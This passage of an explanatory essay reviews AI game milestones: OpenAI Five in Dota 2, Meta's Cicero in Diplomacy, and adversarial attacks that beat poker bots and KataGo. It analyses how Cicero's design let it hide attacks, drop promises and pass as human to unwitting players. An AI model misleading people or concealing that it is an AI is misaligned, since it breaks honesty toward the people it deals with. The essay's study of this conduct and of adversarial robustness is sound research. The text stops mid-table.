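After the match, OpenAI invited fans and top players at the event to challenge the bot, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity*. Engadget's *‘Dota 2’ veterans steamrolled by AI team in exhibition match* reported that the bot "wasn't unbeatable". This is partly because a program that has only played itself has never met an opponent who does something it would not do. In March 2017 an early version beat other bots but became confused against humans. OpenAI then randomly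 varied the units' health, speed and starting level during training to force the bot to cope with unfamiliar situations, and it began to beat people. When one test player later found a way to win consistently, OpenAI increased the variation and the player started to lose.

Quartz reported that the company was not entirely sure it could go from one hero to a team of five.

### Too pessimistic in June, too optimistic in August

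By May 2018 OpenAI Five was about as good as a team of OpenAI employees, who were slightly worse than the average player. In June the company arranged practice games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile and a semi-professional team at the 99th, "expecting to lose soundly". OpenAI Five won two of its first three games against each team.

OpenAI next aimed to beat top professionals at The International that August, with the choice of heroes as the only restriction. "We may not succeed," it warned. It first held a public test, the Benchmark, on 5 August against five players ranked in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported that the program won the best-of-three match but lost the third game, after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it.

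Forecasters expected OpenAI Five to do well at The International, the Dota 2 championship, too. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches*, 48 people gave a combined probability of 89%. OpenAI Five played two games there and lost both, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.89² ≈ 0.79. That is about as bad as the score for the bookmakers' odds on Libratus, which had underestimated the AI.

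The Benchmark was a poor guide to these games, because the human opponents changed more than the program did. The first game was against paiN Gaming, one of the 18 best teams in the world, and the second was against a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI wrote in *The International 2018* (2018) that it had not known beforehand which players would be available, so the forecasters can't have known either.

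The rules had changed as well. At the Benchmark, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. These couriers brought a constant supply of healing items, so OpenAI Five could keep attacking when human players would normally have to retreat. Six days before reporting the losses, OpenAI had started training with the normal single courier, which can be killed. A third party also chose the hero line-ups, whereas OpenAI Five had picked its own in the first two games of the Benchmark.

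OpenAI did not think the courier caused the losses and said the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game. There were only two games, and the opponents, the courier and the choice of heroes had all changed, so nobody can say how much each change mattered. After the losses, PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players* (2018) concluded that robots were not about to replace the human competitors "for the time being", but the program beat the reigning champions less than eight months later.

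### The win over OG and the public arena

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the 2018 winner of The International, by two games to none. Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* reports that the first game lasted more than 30 minutes and that the program played aggressively, paying to revive its heroes immediately, even early in the game. In the one-sided second game, OpenAI Five was destroying important buildings in OG's base by the 17th minute, and OG soon conceded.

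OG were the champions but no longer the best team. The machine learning researcher Alex Irpan (2019) noted the next day that a ranking based on tournament results put them about 11th. He did not think this mattered much, and the program's other results support his view. OpenAI announced that the program had also beaten three professional teams in private, Lithium, SG e-sports and Alliance, each by 2–0. A program only as good as these four teams would win all eight games about once in 256 tries (0.5⁸). But OpenAI chose which private results to announce, so this figure may overstate the evidence.

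OpenAI let the public play against the program from 18 to 21 April to find out whether people could exploit it. The program won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams.

That percentage counts 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before play had properly begun. Most of these teams were probably losing or expected to lose, but a few may have had connection problems. Leaving all of them out gives

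(7,215 − 3,140) / (7,257 − 3,140) = 4,075 / 4,117 ≈ 99.0%

so the result hardly depends on them.

OpenAI Five's 42 losses came against only 29 teams, so teams that had already beaten it once won 13 more games. At the overall loss rate of about 0.6%, an average team would need to play more than 2,000 games to win 13. Some of these teams were therefore much better than the rest or had found something that worked repeatedly, but the totals don't show which.

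### What was left out of the game

OpenAI gradually added more of Dota 2 to the restricted version that the program played. Retraining from scratch after every change would have taken too long, so Berner and colleagues developed a technique they call surgery. They enlarged or rearranged the trained network so that it could handle the new rules and would initially play as well as before, then continued training. They did this more than 20 times in ten months. The last new version of the game came eight days before the match against OG.

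| Restriction | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Both teams play the same heroes | Lifted by the Benchmark, where the pool had 18 heroes |
| No wards, which reveal parts of the map, and no Roshan, a powerful monster | Lifted after June 2018 |
| Five couriers that cannot be killed | Replaced by a single mortal courier in August 2018 |
| Average reaction time of 80 milliseconds | Slowed to 217 milliseconds in the final version |
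| Small pool of heroes | Kept, with 17 of 117 heroes in the final version |
| No items that let a player control several units | Kept |
| Fixed scripts for buying items and running the courier | Kept |
| Data from the game instead of a picture of the screen | Kept |

The figure of 18 heroes comes from PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros*.

The small pool of heroes was the most important restriction. Much of the skill in professional Dota lies in choosing five heroes that work well together and against the other five. With 17 heroes there are about 4.9 million ways to fill the two teams, and with 117 there are about 2 × 10¹⁶, several billion times as many. OpenAI Five had spent months training on the 17-hero version, while OG's players had prepared for tournaments with the full game. The third game of the Benchmark had shown that a bad line-up alone could make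 the program lose.

The program's access to data probably helped it too. At every step, it received the health, position and items of every unit its team could see, while a human has to click to check some of these. Berner and colleagues do not believe this gave it a significant advantage, but they observed that it judged very precisely when a badly wounded hero could safely attack, a decision where exact and instant information should help most. The program's final reaction time is a smaller concern, because it was only slightly shorter than the typical human's 250 milliseconds, and professionals may well be faster than average.

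Some of the differences put the program at a disadvantage. The team thought it would eventually have played better if it had learned to buy its own items, and its data lacked a few details that humans can see.

OpenAI ended the training run on 22 April 2019, with 100 heroes still missing from its version of the game. The match and the arena results show that the program was better than top professionals at the restricted game, but not whether it could have beaten them at the full one. A forecast that AI would beat the Dota 2 champions by 2019 is therefore correct only if the restricted version counts. There is stronger evidence that an existing algorithm could learn a game this long, because one learned the restricted version, which was just as long as the full game.

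### The proposed match between Grok and T1

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match without some of these advantages. He wanted Grok 5, an upcoming model from his company xAI, to play the world's best League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game similar to Dota 2. The model would view the monitor only through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and could not react or click faster than a person. According to Sheep Esports, the reigning world champions, South Korea's T1, accepted immediately.

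Musk also said that Grok 5 could play any game just by reading the instructions and experimenting, according to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*. OpenAI, by contrast, had built and trained its program for Dota 2 alone.

Players strongly favoured T1. Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng, a retired American star, promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok. Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, T1's best-known player, was confident that his team would win. Outlook Respawn's *Faker Confident That T1 Can Beat Musk’s Grok 5 AI* (2025) attributes his confidence to his faith in human instinct, teamwork and experience.

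The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. In mid-October Musk said that Digital Optimus, Tesla's game-playing program, was still learning League of Legends, and he gave no scores or video (BriefTea's *Tesla's Optimus AI plays Counter-Strike and Diablo by watching, says Musk*).

On 1 December Tesla and SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, showed a successor, Groktimus, playing the action game Diablo IV live for three hours (Imperatrice, 2026, *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*). It worked from video of the screen and sent keyboard and mouse commands. According to henry (2026), in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, a fast network turned the last five seconds of video into actions, while a larger Grok model planned ahead. Some viewers suspected that a person had briefly taken over.

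The broadcast shows that a program can now play a fast game from the screen, which neither OpenAI Five nor AlphaStar did. It is weak evidence about how Groktimus would do in a match against T1, because it was fighting the game's monsters alongside three human players, and professionals would look for and exploit its mistakes.

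## Diplomacy: a game of negotiation and trust, and Cicero's result

A Diplomacy player needs help from rivals who want the same territory and may be lying. OpenAI Five's heroes never had to persuade one another, because copies of one network controlled them all and they shared rewards during training. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played Diplomacy well enough to outscore most of the people in an online league, but the test conditions helped it, and how well it negotiated is still disputed.

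### What people expected

When Meta AI announced the result on 22 November 2022, in the post *CICERO*, it wrote that people had viewed Diplomacy for decades as a "near-impossible grand challenge". Researchers had worked on the problem since at least 1988, when Kraus and Lehmann published a Diplomacy program. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes programs of that kind as following hand-written rules and usually negotiating in fixed formats, such as offering or accepting a peace treaty. But Meta had an interest in making the problem look hard. It named nobody who had thought success nearly impossible and gave no date for that view, so the remark can't be scored.

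Noam Brown, who had built Libratus and Pluribus with Tuomas Sandholm, started working on Cicero in 2019 and expected success to take a decade, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. A program that could plan with people and win their trust "seemed like science fiction". His estimate was about seven years too long. Ten years had also been the usual estimate for Go. Brown recalled his estimate only after succeeding, so it should be treated with the same caution as Sandholm's memory of giving Libratus even odds.

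In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes scenarios about the future of AI, posted *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story in which programs learn to play Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025. Cicero finished its league games 14 months after the post, so his forecast was about three years too late if Cicero's level counts as expert. He gave no probability and presented the story only as the most plausible he could write, so it can't be graded with a Brier score.

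Kokotajlo also predicted that developers would make a giant language model one component of a larger system, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning against large numbers of people on a popular website. Meta did combine a language model with a game-playing program, but the model was small and the training used past games. Kokotajlo later commented that Diplomacy had come faster than he expected, though in a less general form. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he said he had imagined that training on games like Diplomacy would lead to useful AI agents. He called this "totally wrong", because the labs trained their agents on mathematics, coding and web research instead.

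Cicero's early arrival is therefore ambiguous evidence about the pace of AI. AI may have progressed faster than Kokotajlo thought, or Diplomacy may have been easier than he expected, since a specialized system was enough to play it well.

A commenter in *On the Diplomacy AI* said they would have given full-press success a 30–45% chance a few weeks earlier. The estimate was made after the announcement and had no deadline, so it is evidence only that at least one observer was not very surprised.

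### Progress in the game without messages

A forecaster in 2021 could have seen that programs were improving quickly at no-press Diplomacy, which is played without negotiation. In 2019 Paquette and colleagues trained a network to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games, and it was far stronger than the best hand-written program. A year later, SearchBot added a short search to imitation. It played anonymously on webDiplomacy.net and ranked in the top 2% of players, according to *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts*. These results made it clear that the tactical half of the problem would be solved before 2029, but they gave no information about how long negotiation would take.

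They also showed that self-play would not be enough, because a program that had learned without human games did well only in two-player Diplomacy. The same problem arises in a simpler case, when two drivers meet on a narrow road and each must swerve left or right. Both going left and both going right are equilibria. A program that practises only with copies of itself will settle on one of these and never crash in training, but it will crash every time if the local drivers use the other side.

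Diplomacy has many such conventions, including which borders neighbours leave undefended and what counts as a hostile move. More computing power doesn't help, because the program has already found a way to play that works well with copies of itself. Six-player poker should in theory have the same problem, but Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suggest that Pluribus avoided it because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

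Pure imitation, by contrast, learns human conventions along with people's mistakes, and a simple trick can fool it. In one position from the Cicero project, a network trained to imitate humans was playing England and gave a 94% probability to moving an army to Norway. Russia then sent the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing. The network now gave an 85% probability to moving the army to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, people usually send such messages after a real agreement, so the network had learned to make the move when thanked for it.

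### Keeping a strong program close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced a compromise called piKL. It assumes that every player wants a high score but also tends to play as people do. A player's policy, π, is the probability of each possible set of orders. For each player, piKL looks for the policy that maximizes

*U* = *u*(π) − λ × *D*(π, τ)

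Here *u*(π) is the expected score, given what the other players are likely to do, and τ is the policy learned by imitating humans. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π departs from τ:

*D*(π, τ) = Σ π(*a*) × ln(π(*a*) / τ(*a*))

The sum runs over every set of orders *a*. It is zero if the two policies are identical and large if π favours orders that people almost never give. The number λ sets the penalty for departing from human play.

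If the other players' policies are held fixed, the best answer has a simple form. The probability of each set of orders is proportional to

τ(*a*) × e^(*Q*(*a*)/λ)

where *Q*(*a*) is its expected score. Suppose that people choose orders A 90% of the time and orders B 10% of the time, but B has an expected score 0.05 higher, on a scale where the whole game is worth 1. With λ at 0.03, the probability of B is

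0.1 × e^(0.05/0.03) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(0.05/0.03)) ≈ 0.37

| λ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10% |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 94% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

Each player's best orders depend on the other players' orders, so piKL repeats the calculation many times and averages the resulting policies, much as poker programs average their strategies over many iterations.

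The method also protects against Russia's trick. The false thanks still raises the probability of a move to Belgium under τ, but the method then lowers that probability because the move has a low expected score for England.

The developers tested whether piKL had to play less like a human to play well. On 226 no-press games, a version with λ set to 0.1 predicted people's moves as accurately as pure imitation did, and it scored much higher in play. This suggests that some of imitation's errors are bad moves that strong human players avoid.

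In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used a form of piKL during self-play. Instead of using one λ, each player draws a value from a range, because people differ in how much they follow convention or calculate. They entered two versions of their program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both versions had a higher average score than any other participant who played more than two games, and they came first and third in an Elo ranking. Self-play could therefore produce a program that played well with humans, as long as human games were used to keep it within familiar conventions.

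### How Cicero planned and wrote

Cicero added conversation to this approach. Meta's team had records of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net, and 40,408 of those games included messages, 12.9 million in total. The team used these records to train a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), which was small for the time.

During each turn, Cicero worked in four steps and repeated them as messages came in.

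1. It predicted everyone's orders from the board and from its own conversations, using a network trained to imitate people.
2. It improved these predictions with piKL and chose its own orders in response.
3. It wrote messages based on the orders it planned for itself and the orders it hoped the recipient would give.
4. It filtered out messages that looked nonsensical, contradicted its plan or would hurt its position.

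Conversations in Diplomacy are private, which complicates the second step. If Cicero, playing Italy, arranges a move with Austria, France should not be able to react to it. Cicero therefore ran piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only its own messages with that player, and then combined the six predictions.

In one example of its planning, Cicero was playing France and proposed to England that they stop fighting. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, and withdrew its own fleet. When England instead replied that it couldn't trust France, Cicero expected an attack and attacked first. In a third version, England agreed on condition that France abandon two valuable territories. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies where they were, because giving up the territories would have left it too exposed.

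The values in this planning came from self-play, but the programs exchanged no messages during training, because simulating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team used a network trained to predict all seven players' orders jointly. People who make deals in private give orders that fit together, so the network learned some of the effects of negotiation without any messages as input.

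The third step needed a language model that would write messages about a given plan. To train it, the team labelled millions of old messages with the orders each was about, using a second model that predicted what the sender and recipient would do if the conversation ended there. Lies would have made some labels wrong, so the team first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. They judged dishonesty by estimating how likely a player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn. On a small hand-labelled test set, the labels contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

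Two expert players then rated messages written for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them.

| Version of the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the conversation | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Also sees the board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Also receives the plan | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The plan clearly helped, but about one message in eight still didn't fit the state of the board. Both raters were members of the team and had picked the situations because they were interesting, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary play.

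Filters screened Cicero's draft messages for the remaining errors. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense, including the common mistake of miscounting armies by one or two. They caught 83% of the nonsense in a test set, and together they rejected 53% of the messages Cicero drafted in its tournament games. Another filter estimated how each message would change the recipient's behaviour and rejected any that would hurt Cicero, for example by revealing an attack.

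### The league games

Cicero played 40 games in a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It faced 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while theirs was 12.4%.

| Comparison group | Cicero's place |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 |
| Played more than one game | 4th of 46 |
| Played at least five games | 2nd of 19 |

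Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, who were ranked by the average of their best three games. It played under the name Franz Broseph, according to *Meta AI announces Cicero*.

"More than double the average score" makes the margin sound larger than it was. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained also lowered its opponents' average. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%, and Cicero's score was 1.8 times that.

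Luck is unlikely to explain the whole margin. In simulated games with the same scoring, Brown and colleagues reported a score of 32.0% ± 1.7% over 280 games. If 1.7 points is one standard error and the league games varied about as much, the standard error for 40 games would be

1.7 × √(280 / 40) ≈ 4.5 points

Cicero was therefore about two and a half standard errors above an equal share. The rankings are less reliable because most people played few games. The top five places went to people who had played once. The only regular player ahead of Cicero averaged 35% over 11 games. By the same estimate, the gap between them is about one standard error, so either could have been the better player.

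### Scoring, short turns and anonymity

The league's games ended after eight game years, at the end of 1908, unless someone had already won outright. Each player's score was proportional to the square of the number of supply centres they held. If four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, the leader's score is

12² / (12² + 10² + 8² + 4²) = 144 / 324 ≈ 44%

Under this system, a player can do well by being one of the largest powers at the deadline, without eliminating the others. The results don't show how often Cicero would win a game with no time limit, where the other players would have more turns to unite against the leader.

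Negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn. Cicero used a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent, so it could draft replies to six people at once. This was probably a considerable advantage, because a person has to write replies one after another. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues suspect that time pressure is one reason why Cicero's errors did not reveal that it was an AI. They expect longer negotiations to be harder because players then discuss their plans in more detail.

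It also mattered that the other players did not know Cicero was a program. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that the team knew it could not pass as human if players questioned it. In earlier no-press experiments, several people had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. Kokotajlo told Collier that Cicero "was kind of cheating", because it only matched humans who did not know what it was. As he remembered it, the developers feared that people could talk it into giving up everything it had.

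The supplement gives a different reason for the secrecy, which is that players who knew about the program would favour or shun it whatever it did. Six players who agree to attack the seventh can beat almost anyone, so a test with full disclosure would partly have measured prejudice. Secrecy was a reasonable way to measure playing strength. But outside games, people often know when they are dealing with an AI system, and Cicero's result doesn't show that a program can win their trust.

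The league's strength is also hard to judge. The published table lists scores but no outside ratings or titles, and 37 of the 82 people played Cicero only once. Cicero was clearly better than the typical player in this league, but it is less certain that it had reached the level of the "human experts" in Kokotajlo's scenario. By a stricter standard, such as beating the best players in slow games, his forecast may have been too early rather than three years late. After AlphaStar's result, judging the StarCraft forecasts had also depended on how strictly they were read.

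### How much did the talking contribute?

Cicero could have scored well through good tactics alone, even if its messages did little more than keep neighbouring players calm. Support orders offer a way to check this, because a player who supports another's attack has to know where the attack is going. Brown and colleagues counted how often such orders worked in the league games. For comparison, they computed the orders Cicero would have given before exchanging any messages that turn, and the orders Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have given.

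| Average per game | Supports that changed the result | Supported moves that were actually played |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus | 0.98 | 1.58 |
| Cicero before talking | 1.10 | 2.08 |
| Cicero after talking | 1.48 | 2.60 |
| Human players | 1.72 | 3.51 |

Cicero's messages increased its successful coordination by about a quarter. The humans coordinated 35% more often than Cicero but scored less than half as much. The most likely explanation is that Cicero made up for weaker cooperation with better tactics.

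*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wongkamjan and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. They had people play about two dozen new games with Cicero, which consistently outplayed them but was weak at persuasion and deception, the skills that had made Diplomacy seem so much harder than Go or poker.

Cicero's design helps explain the weakness. It considered only how a message would affect the current turn, so it could not build a friendship to use three game years later. Its plans consisted only of orders, so it could not plan to ask a question, give an explanation or share information at the right time. It also sometimes contradicted itself. In a test game against one of its developers, it asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move.

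Games between programs would have been an easy way to study this, but they turned out to be misleading. Cicero played against six programs that imitated humans. They had learned that friendly players write often, so they cooperated with whoever wrote most, whatever the messages contained. Cicero scored 32.0% against them, compared with 13.7% when it sent no messages, but this gap is weak evidence that it negotiated well. Its score rose to 35.8% without the nonsense filters, and to 50.4% with a setting that made it send about four times as many messages. Against six copies of Cicero, the same setting raised the score only from 14.3% to 15.7%, which is within the margin of error.

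### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". But Popular Science put "deceit" in its headline, and the podcast No Priors introduced an interview with Noam Brown by saying that Cicero can "lie, scheme, build trust, pass as human". The commenter in *On the Diplomacy AI* did not find Cicero's capacity for deception surprising or dangerous in itself, but objected that Meta had hidden it behind words like "cooperation".

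The developers had a basis for their claim. Cicero wrote its messages from the orders it intended to give at that moment, so it did not set out to describe a false plan. This method was meant to keep it from promising Austria peace after deciding to attack, as a human liar would. A filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a test, but those that got through were errors rather than strategy.

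Two other parts of the design make "honest" too generous a description of Cicero. One is the filter that rejected messages likely to hurt Cicero's position, which let the program keep quiet about an attack while talking to the victim about something else. Most Diplomacy players would consider this fair play, but it is still a way to mislead someone.

The other is that Cicero could change its mind without warning. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and nothing required it to keep a promise. When it finally chose its orders, it picked those with the highest value of

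*u*(*a*) + 0.003 × ln τ(*a*)

where τ is again the imitation policy, which takes the conversation into account. Suppose that, after what Cicero has said, a human in its place would be ten times as likely to keep the agreement as to break it. The formula then favours keeping it by only

0.003 × ln 10 ≈ 0.007

so Cicero would break the agreement if it expected to gain more than 0.7 percentage points of score, when an average player gets 14.3. It meant what it wrote when it wrote it, but its promises were worth very little if a better opportunity came up.

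Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Cicero mostly avoided lying, if that means stating a plan it did not have, but its design allowed it to stay silent about an attack and drop an ally without notice, which a broader definition of deception would include. Comparing how often Cicero and the humans in the same games kept their promises would be more informative than either label.

### General language models at the table

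Cicero was a specialized system with many separately trained parts. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether general language models can play full-press Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that describes the board in text clearly enough for a model with 24 billion parameters to finish games reliably. Larger models played best, and smaller ones played adequately.

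Negotiation did not always help the models. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 planned well when players could not communicate, but its score fell sharply once they could, while some other models' scores stayed level or improved slightly. An analysis of 1,864 messages found that what the models wrote nearly always matched their stated aims, and that they mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides. They rarely changed their approach after a betrayal. People had feared almost the opposite from a program trained to win at Diplomacy, and this behavior would make the models easy to exploit.

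These findings may not apply to current models, since o1 dates from 2024. It is also hard to tell from final scores how a model negotiates. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) therefore uses a language model to classify the tactics in each message, compares the models' tactics with those of human players, and examines which tactics are associated with success.

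None of this work repeats Cicero's test against people. The prediction market Manifold has a question about such a test, *Will general purpose AI models beat average score of human players*. A model with no training for the task would have to play 40 games on webDiplomacy by 2028 and beat the average human score, though not double it. Traders have put the chance at 56%, which looks low given how quickly general models have improved at other tasks, though someone would also have to organize the games.

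## Searches for weaknesses in winning programs

A match or a league like Cicero's shows only how a program does against the opponents it happens to face. OpenAI's public arena went further, and a few teams there beat OpenAI Five repeatedly. Since 2016, several research teams have searched directly for the opponent a program plays worst against.

### Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a player picks rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always picks paper wins 40% of the rounds and loses 30%, so the player loses an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. No other reply does better, so the player's exploitability is 0.1.

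The same player can still beat weaker opponents. Each time an opponent picks scissors, the player gains 0.1 on average. Each paper costs 0.1, and rock makes no difference. Against someone who picks scissors half the time and the others a quarter each, the player therefore wins

0.5 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025

points a round. A long match between these two would produce a clear winner without revealing that constant paper beats that winner.

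Exploitability is less informative in games such as chess and Go. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line is as exploitable as one that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning reply.

### Local best response in poker

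*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a way to test programs for no-limit hold'em, where nobody can compute exact exploitability. The tester can look up how often the program would take each action with each possible hand, and uses this after every action to update the probability of each of the 1,326 hands the program might hold. It then picks the bet that would earn the most if nobody bet again.

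Say the pot is 100 chips and the tester would win 55% of the time if both players checked to the end, for an average of 55 chips. If it bets 100 instead, the program folds 40% of its hands, and the tester beats the remaining hands 45% of the time. The bet is worth

0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (0.45 × 200 − 0.55 × 100) = 61

so the tester bets. Because it plays legal poker, its average winnings can't exceed those of a perfect opponent, and they give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

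The table shows the tester's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand). A player who always folds loses 750 mbb/hand. The DeepStack results come from Moravčík and colleagues.

| Program | Tester only folds or calls | Tester can also bet the pot or all its chips in the last two rounds | Tester can choose from 56 actions in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (2014) | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
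| Slumbot (2016) | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 (2016) | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Program that groups no cards | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, where the top three programs beat one another by less than 24 mbb/hand. The tester won several big blinds a hand from both, and more from Slumbot than from Act1, although Slumbot had finished ahead. The competition results were therefore a poor guide to how badly a program could lose.

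Lisý and Bowling found that most of these losses came from treating similar hands as identical. Their tester beat the programs heavily using only pot-sized bets, which the programs almost always had in their simplified games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) instead attributes the losses to rounding bet sizes, the weakness that had hurt Claudico when opponents bet unexpected amounts. Rounding did explain the losses of the program that grouped no cards, since it lost only when the tester used unfamiliar bets.

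That program also shows why a test that finds no weakness proves little. The tester lost 536 mbb/hand to it when using only familiar bets, but a perfect opponent limited to the same bets would have won 90 mbb/hand. So DeepStack may have weaknesses too, as Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge. The test does show that DeepStack lacked the gross flaws of the competition programs, including the one that unfamiliar bets exposed.

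There is less evidence about Libratus. Lisý and Bowling did not test its predecessor, Baby Tartanian8, which had won the 2016 competition, because its developers could not help before the paper's deadline. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) lists no local best response result for Libratus either. It reports that local best response lost 881 mbb/hand to ReBeL, the program the paper introduces. ReBeL also beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had faced Libratus, by 165 ± 69 mbb/hand over 7,500 hands.

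Libratus would probably have done much better than Slumbot against the tester, because it stopped grouping cards from the third betting round on, where the tester did the most damage to other programs. The professionals also spent 20 days looking for weaknesses. But they could not look up Libratus's probabilities, so their failure is weaker evidence than a failed computer search would have been.

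These scores apply only to the version tested. In the main settings, the tester called in the first two rounds to build a bigger pot, but *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) reports that this no longer helped against a newer Slumbot.

### How an attacker learned to beat KataGo

In Go, the clearest results concern KataGo, a free program that David Wu published in 2019 and trained mainly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned from its own moves but not from KataGo's. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo, then faced stronger versions and finally ones that searched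 more before each move.

The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules, KataGo then got no credit for territory that still contained the attacker's hopeless stones. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar flaw in their own Go program, and noted that human players would have removed such stones and given the program the win. A simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

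Wang and colleagues then trained another attacker against KataGo with this rule in place, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new attacker wins by capturing stones rather than by exploiting the scoring rules. It sets up a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it by filling the last empty points next to it. KataGo's network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning at 99% until just before the capture, often until the move before.

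In one game, KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. Wu suggested that such programs have trouble judging rings, which are rare in normal games. In support of this, the researchers took a position from a real game and broke the ring by changing the colour of a single stone. The change barely affected the score and did not alter the best moves, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

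Searching more helped KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. The table gives the attacker's results against KataGo without the passing rule. A visit is one step of the search, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits a move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
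| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits can take over an hour a move on a good home computer. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had made a mistake, and it chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker was bad at Go. A novice on the team beat it, and it was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, after more than 2,300 games on the KGS server. By the Elo formula, its 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it more than 600 points above KataGo, a rating that would not reflect its general strength at Go.

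### Kellin Pelrine's wins by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the ring attack by studying the attacker's games, then used it without computer help during play. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine handicap stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose.

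Other Go programs had the same flaw as KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another very strong program, and other people used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. ELF OpenGo had earlier won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. AlphaGo was not among the programs attacked, so nobody knows whether Lee Sedol could have won his 2016 match this way. During that match, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", which describes KataGo well.

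### Three defences that failed

In December 2022 Wu began using ring positions to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after more training the attacker won 47% of games against a May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others by training new attackers against each defended program. One of the other defences was nine rounds of alternating training, in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

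| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
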